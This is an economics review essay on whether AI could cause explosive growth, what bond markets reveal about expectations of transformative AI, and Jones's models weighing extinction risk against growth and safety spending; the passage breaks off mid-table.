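Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One curve that fits the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about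 2% a year. AI that replaces workers and researchers would restore the loop.

The historical evidence for this loop is thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. An exact match would happen by chance only once in 120 tries, but five regions is a small sample. Data on ancient output are also too poor to show whether growth accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500.

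Davidson gave more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century, and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these lower bounds gives an overall chance of at least 10%. The 30% figure now looks too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a median forecast of 2032 for transformative AI, as of April 2026, from the forecasting site Metaculus. If such AI is 90% likely this century and Davidson's one in three estimate is unchanged, his overall lower bound rises to 30%.

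The economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American statistics on productivity, wages and capital. Davidson reports that five of Nordhaus's seven tests found none, and that the other two pointed to explosive growth only around 2100. However, the data ended in 2014, before the first large language models, and covered information technology as a whole. The tests are evidence that earlier computers were not leading to a singularity, but they can't rule out that later AI will lead to one.

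Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of all work that AI would take over or assist within ten years, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He took the savings from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants, which were far weaker than today's AI agents. Tripling both inputs would raise the gain to about 6%, or 0.6% a year, which is large by ordinary standards but far from explosive. His method could hardly produce explosive growth, because it adds up cost savings and leaves out the feedback loop from output to research.

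In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed much more capable AI that could substitute broadly for human labour. They examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Progress since then has made the kind of AI they assumed more likely to arrive soon, but has not shown how it would affect the economy.

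### Clancy against Besiroglu

Besiroglu and Clancy debated whether AI will cause explosive growth in Asterisk's 2023 issue on AI (*03*). Both assumed that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%. Clancy pointed out that growth of 20% a year for ten years would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade.

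Clancy relied mainly on the record of past automation. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year, even as automation gave companies more money and more reason to automate the remaining work. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. He added that companies can buy more computing power far faster than a country can raise and train more engineers.

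They also disagreed about how much the remaining human tasks would matter. Besiroglu claimed that even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred. The weak-links formula with an elasticity of one half shows how this is possible. If automation gives three quarters of the economy's tasks unlimited output, total output rises fourfold. If the displaced workers all move into the remaining quarter, each of those tasks gets four times as many people, which multiplies output by four again, for a sixteenfold gain overall. How much this raises the growth rate depends on how long the automation takes.

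| Years taken to automate three quarters of tasks | Growth added per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 2.8% |

At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the total gain from automation is about sevenfold, which would still add 22% a year if automation took ten years. So even with permanent bottlenecks, growth could be very fast for a decade unless automation is slow.

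Clancy expected AI to change the economy slowly, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and researchers have to wait for a disease to progress before they can tell whether a drug works. Many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Doctors, plumbers and accountants need licences. People like to see live musicians. Some extra intelligence would also be wasted, for example if rival advertisers used AI against each other. Clancy thought these bottlenecks might together prevent explosive growth, though he did not think any one of them would.

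Besiroglu thought that enough money and intelligence could shorten many of the delays. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of learning from one failure at a time, and better simulations could replace some experiments. He was unsure about regulation, but thought the enormous profits would give people strong reasons to remove or avoid the rules. Clancy answered that this assumed AI would already be very powerful, which was partly what they were debating.

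By the end of their debate, Besiroglu thought any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy still distrusted economic models applied so far outside historical experience. They agreed that explosive growth requires automation to be complete or much faster than in the past, so evidence about the speed of automation bears most directly on their disagreement.

### Harder ideas and substitutes for researchers

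That speed depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the study behind Jones and Tonetti's choice of φ. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

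AI could increase research effort enormously, but technology would improve by less. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, multiplying research effort by a thousand would eventually make technology only ten times better. That would still be an enormous change if it happened within a few decades. The estimate is an average over the whole economy, and some fields may have much better returns to research.

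In AI research itself, the crucial question is whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while computing power stays the same, and the two initially contribute equally to progress, the effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Increase in the pace of research |
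|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

Economists do not know which row is closest to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on leading AI companies. In their basic model, computing power and researchers could easily replace each other. In a second model, where useful experiments must grow along with the best models, the two were complements and the elasticity was about zero. At zero, a thousand times more researchers would add nothing to progress without more computing power.

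Other research suggests that buying more computing power can speed up discovery. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a study by Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson. The study found that capital, including computers, contributes a much larger share of progress in computer vision than in older kinds of research. If the same became true of research in general, long-run growth would be three to eight times higher. From 2% a year, growth would rise to 6–16%, a historic acceleration but still below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

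### What AI has done so far

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and their experience looks like a case of weak links. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match either. To illustrate, if coding took 36% of the work on each release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30%. Even instant coding would increase them by only 56%. A larger increase would require AI to speed up the other work too, such as testing and deciding what to build.

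Scientists report similar delays. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. The survey answers are scientists' impressions, not measurements of discoveries, but they fit Clancy's prediction better than Besiroglu's.

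Accounts from inside Google DeepMind conflict on how much AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts could be right if AI's help has offset the growing difficulty of the research, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

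Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it had solved 94% by September. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic.

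These successes make advanced AI more likely to arrive soon, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect total output. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of what the American economy produces in a year. Davidson discussed the objection that no part of the economy was growing at close to 30% a year. AI companies now grow much faster than that, but as he noted, many small industries have done so without changing overall growth.

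The economics newsletter The Overshoot reported in 2026 that American productivity growth was only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend. During the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7% for about eight years, which left it 14% above the old trend (Klein 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Rates*). AI could therefore raise growth as much as that boom did and still leave it far from explosive.

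### The interest-rate test

Long-term bond prices might reveal whether investors expect explosive growth. Chow and colleagues propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so expecting either explosive growth or extinction should push real rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret, because explosive growth might raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

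In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

ρ + δ + gamma × g,

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ at 1%, gamma at 1 and no danger, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Certain growth of 30% would give 31%, and a 10% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would give 13%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth, and higher growth expectations were associated with higher rates. None of these economies was close to growing by 30% a year, so using the link to detect explosive growth means extending it far beyond the data.

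Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, observed that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong.

However, the test is much better at detecting near-certainty than moderate concern. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, everyone will either be dead or be so rich that another dollar is worth almost nothing. The bond is then valuable only if neither happens, so its price falls by 20%. That adds only 0.74 percentage points to the yearly interest rate.

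| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth before the bond matures | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Rise in the 10-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors did not think explosive growth or extinction was nearly certain, but weak evidence that they thought the chance was below 20%. Greater uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when unsure about their future income.

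Halperin made a similarly limited claim in a podcast interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The US 30-year real interest rate was then 2.75%, the highest in over 20 years but still within the historical range. He took this as evidence that markets did not strongly expect 30% growth in the next few decades. He added that a rise in growth from today's 2–3% to 5% would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

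### Why have real rates risen?

Real rates have kept rising. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that they had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies. On 2 December, the American 10-year real rate was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). A 20% chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years could account for 2.2 percentage points of that. Without that chance, the rate would be about 0.7%, which is low but possible, since real rates were well below zero during the pandemic. So we can't tell from the level of rates alone what investors believe about AI.

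AI has probably pushed up interest rates for a reason that has little to do with such beliefs. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin mentioned a Meta bond sale of about $27 billion. This borrowing raises the demand for savings even if the data centres never produce more than ordinary growth.

The rise in interest rates has other plausible causes. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps in real rates after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Governments are also borrowing heavily. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) looked at a week in November when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Long-term rates barely moved, so Brooks attributes their rise to government deficits rather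 than AI, though this evidence comes from a single week.

In a broader study, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) find that neither fiscal news nor AI news explains much of the recent rise in the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary shocks. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the rate's movements in the three days around important news. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around the release of major AI models. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

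The fall in long-term interest rates around AI releases is the most direct challenge to the test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls occurred mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. The pattern mostly remained after comparing the releases with other dates and controlling for economic news.

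Taken at face value, a simple model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or reduced the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange reaction to good news about AI's abilities. Andrews and Farboodi offer several other explanations. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. The households that determine bond prices may also expect to lose income while shareholders gain. Another explanation, set out in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster productivity growth makes government debt safer, so investors accept lower interest on it.

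If any of these effects is strong, real rates could stay moderate even as investors come to expect much faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because its progress moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it.

Another objection is that growth's effect on interest rates depends on what people could buy in a richer future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of today's goods, extra money would matter less later. But if AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford it, which would hold interest rates down.

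Investors may also be wrong, as Chow and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Todd's scores make this more plausible, because even forecasters with excellent records underestimated AI. Bond investors have much more money at stake than forecasters do, but someone who buys a 30-year bond and correctly expects explosive growth in year 20 may have to wait a long time for market prices to reflect it.

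## Jones's AI dilemma: how much extinction risk growth is worth

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) calculates the largest chance of human extinction that a social planner should accept in return for faster growth from AI. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause explosive growth, but the paper assumes that it raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. The largest acceptable risk ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending mainly on risk aversion (gamma) and on whether AI also makes people live longer.

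### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler of two models in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption grows at rate g while it runs, and each year of use carries a risk δ of extinction. The planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)),

which is the probability of survival times the utility of the consumption people end up with, starting from today's level, c₀. Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The discount rate and the size of the population then affect the gain and the loss equally, so neither changes the answer.

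As in Jones's roulette model, the planner weighs extra growth against the lives at risk, and should keep the AI running until

value of a year of life = g / δ.

American estimates put the value of a typical 40-year-old's life at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Switching the AI on is therefore worthwhile only if it adds more than six percentage points of growth for each percentage point of yearly extinction risk.

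Suppose the AI gives 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. The planner runs it until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With gamma at 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33%.

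With gamma at 2, the value of a year of life is 7 times relative consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With gamma at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the chance of extinction is 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

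Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". His equations give the following results for a wider range.

| Yearly risk while the AI runs | Gamma = 1: years of use | Gamma = 1: total chance of extinction | Gamma = 2: years of use | Gamma = 2: total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
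| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With gamma at 1, a safer AI makes extinction more likely because the planner uses it for much longer. With gamma at 2, the total probability of extinction never goes much above 5%.

Whether AI is worth using depends as much on the growth rate as on the risk. Jones assumed 10% growth, a figure deliberately favorable to AI. If the weak links he has since written about limited growth to 5%, an AI with a 1% yearly extinction risk would not be worth using.

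The simple model also assumes that consumption stays constant when the AI is off. Tom Houlden relaxed this assumption in an online extension of the paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), by letting ordinary growth of 2% a year continue. The AI then adds only eight percentage points to growth, and the future it endangers is richer. With gamma just above 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With gamma at 2, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

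### One gamble, with and without longer lives

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a one-time chance of killing everyone immediately. If U is the total welfare the planner expects, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (U without AI / U with AI).

This avoids having to guess the risk, since anyone can compare the cut-off with their own estimate. With gamma at 2, Jones's formula for welfare, per person alive today, is

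U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and 7 is the ceiling on the utility a person can get from a year of life. The rate r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1% a year and the death rate at 1%, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, so r is 2%.

| Outcome, gamma = 2 | Welfare, in years of today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
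|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | |
| AI, 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI, immediate singularity | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth, death rate halved | 458 | 29% |
| AI, immediate singularity, death rate halved | 467 | 30.4% |

Because of the ceiling, even infinite consumption raises expected welfare only from 325 to 350. Halving the death rate gives people more years to enjoy. It lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the maximum possible welfare from 350 to 467.

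Jones reports the same pattern for gamma at 3, but not for gamma close to 1.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 1 or less, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a gamma above 1. At 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate, his formula gives a maximum acceptable extinction risk of about 10% for fast growth alone.

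Once AI lengthens lives, growth hardly affects how much extinction risk is worth taking. By the same formula, halving the death rate while growth stayed at 2% would justify a risk of about 26% with gamma at 2. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but a person who avoids dying of cancer gains exactly what a person killed by AI loses. Notes on a lecture from Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, describe this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

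Bostrom's argument about superintelligence has the same structure as Jones's. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The risk he finds acceptable is far higher than Jones's because he counts only people now alive and assumes a much larger gain in lifespan than Jones's doubling.

Jones rejected one implication of his equations in a September 2025 talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). He said there was "no way" he would take a one in three chance of killing everyone for faster growth, and concluded that his own gamma must be above 1. He was then surprised that, with a gamma of 3, he should still accept a one in four chance of extinction if AI halved mortality.

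In that talk he gave cut-offs for fast growth alone of 2% with gamma at 2 and 0.5% with gamma at 3, well below the working paper's 4.9% and 1.9%. The difference probably comes from a model change that Houlden describes. The planner now adds up the lifetime welfare of people born at each date, with one discount rate for a person's own later years and another for later generations. With both rates at 1%, this calculation gives cut-offs of about 2% and 0.5%. In this version, much more of the welfare at stake belongs to people born later, whom ordinary growth would make rich without any gamble.

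### Caring more about the future

Jones finds that if AI does not lengthen lives, a planner who cares more about later generations accepts less extinction risk. When he lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, the highest risk the planner would accept for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with gamma at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with gamma at 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as r does.

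If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30% to 91%, or from 27% to 91% with gamma at 3. After this change, r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Dividing by an r eleven times smaller makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable, so the planner would accept odds of almost ten to one against survival.

This result comes more from population growth than from longer lives. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, the population would be about 150 times its size without AI, and a patient planner counts all of those people.

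Jones uses an example to try to show that this does not matter. In it, the number of births is fixed and there is no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive, and the planner accepts up to a 50% risk, which is still enormous but far below 91%.

In the later version of the model, the cut-off drops to about 25%. A person who discounts their own future at 1% a year values 200 years of life only a third more than 100, since the added years come late, and (1 − p) × 4/3 exceeds 1 only if the risk p is below 25%. In his July 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones reports that this holds even if the planner does not discount later generations. So patience does not lower the cut-off, and it need not raise it anywhere near 90%.

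All these versions compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, and they assume that without AI the death rate would stay at today's level forever. If ordinary research would instead halve the death rate in 50 years, the cut-offs with gamma at 2 are much lower, because a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction to get a cure 50 years early. The 91% cut-off falls to about 22%, and the 29% cut-off at the original discount rate falls to about 20%.

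### Is a risk to everyone like the death of a few?

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that treating extinction as worse could make the cut-offs more cautious. Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also questions whether human extinction is just the death of all individuals.

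People who value humanity's survival for its own sake, or the continuation of its cultures and projects, will reject the equivalence between a 10% chance of extinction and the death of 10% of the population. Even a planner who only adds up individual welfare has reason to reject it. The two are equally bad in the model because a population that loses a tenth of its members never catches up, so every later generation is a tenth smaller too. Real populations can recover, and if this one did so steadily over 30 years, a 10% chance of extinction would be about four times as bad as the death of 10%, with gamma at 2 and Jones's original discount rate. The gap would be larger at lower discount rates.

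The mortality exception depends on treating extinction as equivalent to the sum of the individual deaths. Curing cancer saves individuals, while the AI gamble also puts at risk everyone who might live after them. A planner who sees extinction as worse than that sum would still value the cure highly, but would accept less risk to get it.

Gamma poses a related problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same utility formula but warns that it ties humanity's willingness to risk extinction to one person's willingness to shift consumption over time, and the two need not be the same.

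In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), AI can change population growth directly, for example because AI systems count as beings whose welfare matters. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk is 52%. It falls to 36% if value rises only with the logarithm of population, and to 8% with a formula that makes the planner even more cautious.

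Harsimony also warns that a society that repeatedly used the 52% version's rule would end in ruin, since ever faster population growth could justify any risk. The danger is more limited in Jones's original model with gamma at 2. Even immortality and infinite consumption together would raise welfare only from 325 to 700, so a quick series of gambles, each worth taking, could add up to at most a 54% chance of extinction.

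### How solid are gamma and the ceiling?

Jones's caution about growth rests on a gamma of 2 or more. Lashkari points out that one kind of evidence suggests a much lower gamma. Several studies find that the value of life rises by only about 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, whereas a gamma above 1 should make it rise faster than income. In Jones's formula, these estimates imply a gamma of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

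With the parameter at 0.5, the planner in the simple model would never switch the AI off, at either a 1% or a 2% yearly risk, just as research never stopped in the roulette model. It seems more sensible to reject this result and conclude that one parameter cannot describe both how people pay for car safety and how humanity should treat extinction. But that conclusion also weakens the cautious answers, which come from the same formula.

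The ceiling on utility is another weak point. Houlden mentions Trammell's argument that an infinitely rich person today could live better than an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago, because there are many more things to buy. New inventions may therefore raise the ceiling. If AI raised it by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the extinction-risk cut-off for 10% growth with gamma at 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 14%.

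Jones also sets the utility of being dead at zero and treats extinction as the worst outcome. Some existential catastrophes, such as permanent global tyranny, might be worse. If the bad outcome were as far below zero as life without AI is above it, the 4.9% cut-off would fall to 2.5%.

Lashkari adds that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe well enough for a simple comparison with a cut-off. Some people prefer to judge a gamble by its worst plausible odds. If the cut-off were 4.9% and credible estimates of the risk ran from 1% to 10%, a planner with this preference would reject AI even if the average estimate were 3%.

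### Who gains and who decides

The planner assumes that everyone shares equally in faster growth. A participant in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* called this assumption "laughably naïve". Suppose AI brought 10% growth to a tenth of the population and nothing to the rest, while everyone bore the risk. With gamma at 2, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. If AI also lengthened lives, but only for that tenth, the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 4%. The people who gained would still find the higher risks worthwhile for themselves.

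The entrepreneurs who build AI may be the ones who decide how much risk to take. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that they may tolerate more risk than the average person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a separate analysis posted on the EA Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

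Competition makes the dilemma worse. In his 2025 talk, Jones described how the head of an AI laboratory might reason that if five rivals are racing anyway, stopping alone will not save anyone, so it is better to race and try to be careful. All the laboratories might prefer to slow down together. He suggested a very large tax on the chips used to train AI, which governments could verify and which would slow every laboratory at once.

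Income also affects the decision. With gamma at 2, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a person who consumes half the American average would run the AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would never switch it on. Jones infers that people in poor countries may accept more risk than people in rich ones.

Jones's formula is unreliable at low levels of consumption. With gamma at 2 and a year of life in America valued at six times annual consumption, it implies that life is no better than death at about $5,700 of consumption a year. With gamma at 3, that threshold rises to about $11,000. Yet billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year and plainly want to go on living.

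### What happens without the gamble

Jones assumes that a society that refuses AI faces no risk of extinction. In the simple model, other extinction risks would make no difference if they were the same with and without AI, because they would lower the value of both futures equally. Like mortality, they matter if AI changes them.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, and AI would eliminate that risk if humanity survived its introduction. With gamma at 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable one-time risk from AI rises from 4.9% to about 9.6%. It rises to about 13% if the annual risk is 0.18%, the rate implied by Ord's estimate, although more than half of the total risk in that estimate comes from AI itself. Accounting for the danger of technological stagnation, which is central to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, can therefore more than double the acceptable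 risk in Jones's model.

The richer model also assumes that AI is perfectly safe once the world has survived its introduction. If AI instead left a lasting hazard of 0.1% a year, the acceptable one-time risk would fall from 4.9% to almost nothing, because the yearly danger would cancel the whole benefit of growing at 10% instead of 2%. Jones's cut-offs therefore apply only to AI that poses a transition risk and no state risk, and few people who worry about AI think the danger would end after its introduction.

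Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He also stresses that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Jones later built a model of safety spending, and Houlden added delay to this one. Even with a cut-off of 29%, a 29% risk is not acceptable if some effort could reduce it to 5%. With gamma at 2 and the death rate halved, the future with AI is worth 458 years of today's consumption per person, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth more than four and a half years' consumption for everyone alive.

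## How much to pay for safety: Jones and Growiec and Prettner

Jones's 2024 model left out the option of paying to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI regardless and calculates how much of its income a society should spend on making extinction less likely.

Jones starts with a comparison to Covid-19. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The comparison is loose, as he acknowledges, because the pandemic was short and there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount to give up.

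The value that US government agencies place on a life is a better guide. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 6% of GDP a year. This amount is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, counting only the interests of those now alive. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

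### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a period of T years. During that period, people can spend a share s of GDP each year on reducing it. The risk is then

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s).

Here δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, and φ (phi) is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove. T × s is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

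The benefit of spending on safety is the value of the lives it could save. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times average annual American consumption, or 4.5 years' consumption for each of a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years. The figure falls to about 120 because the risk comes ten years from now, when that person has fewer years left, and because Jones discounts the future at 1% a year. Removing all the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP.

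Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × (value of removing all the removable risk) < 1.

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so people should spend something. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and they should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if money could remove only a tenth of the risk.

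In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. He varied the risk from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99, along with the value of life and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

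### Counting the cost of every year

These results cannot be right as they stand, because people spend more on safety than it is worth to them. In the baseline, safety spending takes 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. It lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The spending totals 158% of a year's GDP and removes two thirds of the risk, but removing all of it would be worth only 60% of a year's GDP.

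The equations in Jones's March 2025 draft appear to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year's cost. The last column below shows the results with all ten years' costs included. Those figures, and the first column's results for risks of 5% and 10%, are calculated from his equations but do not appear in his paper.

| Case | Best spending per year, Jones's equations | Best spending per year, all costs counted |
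|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
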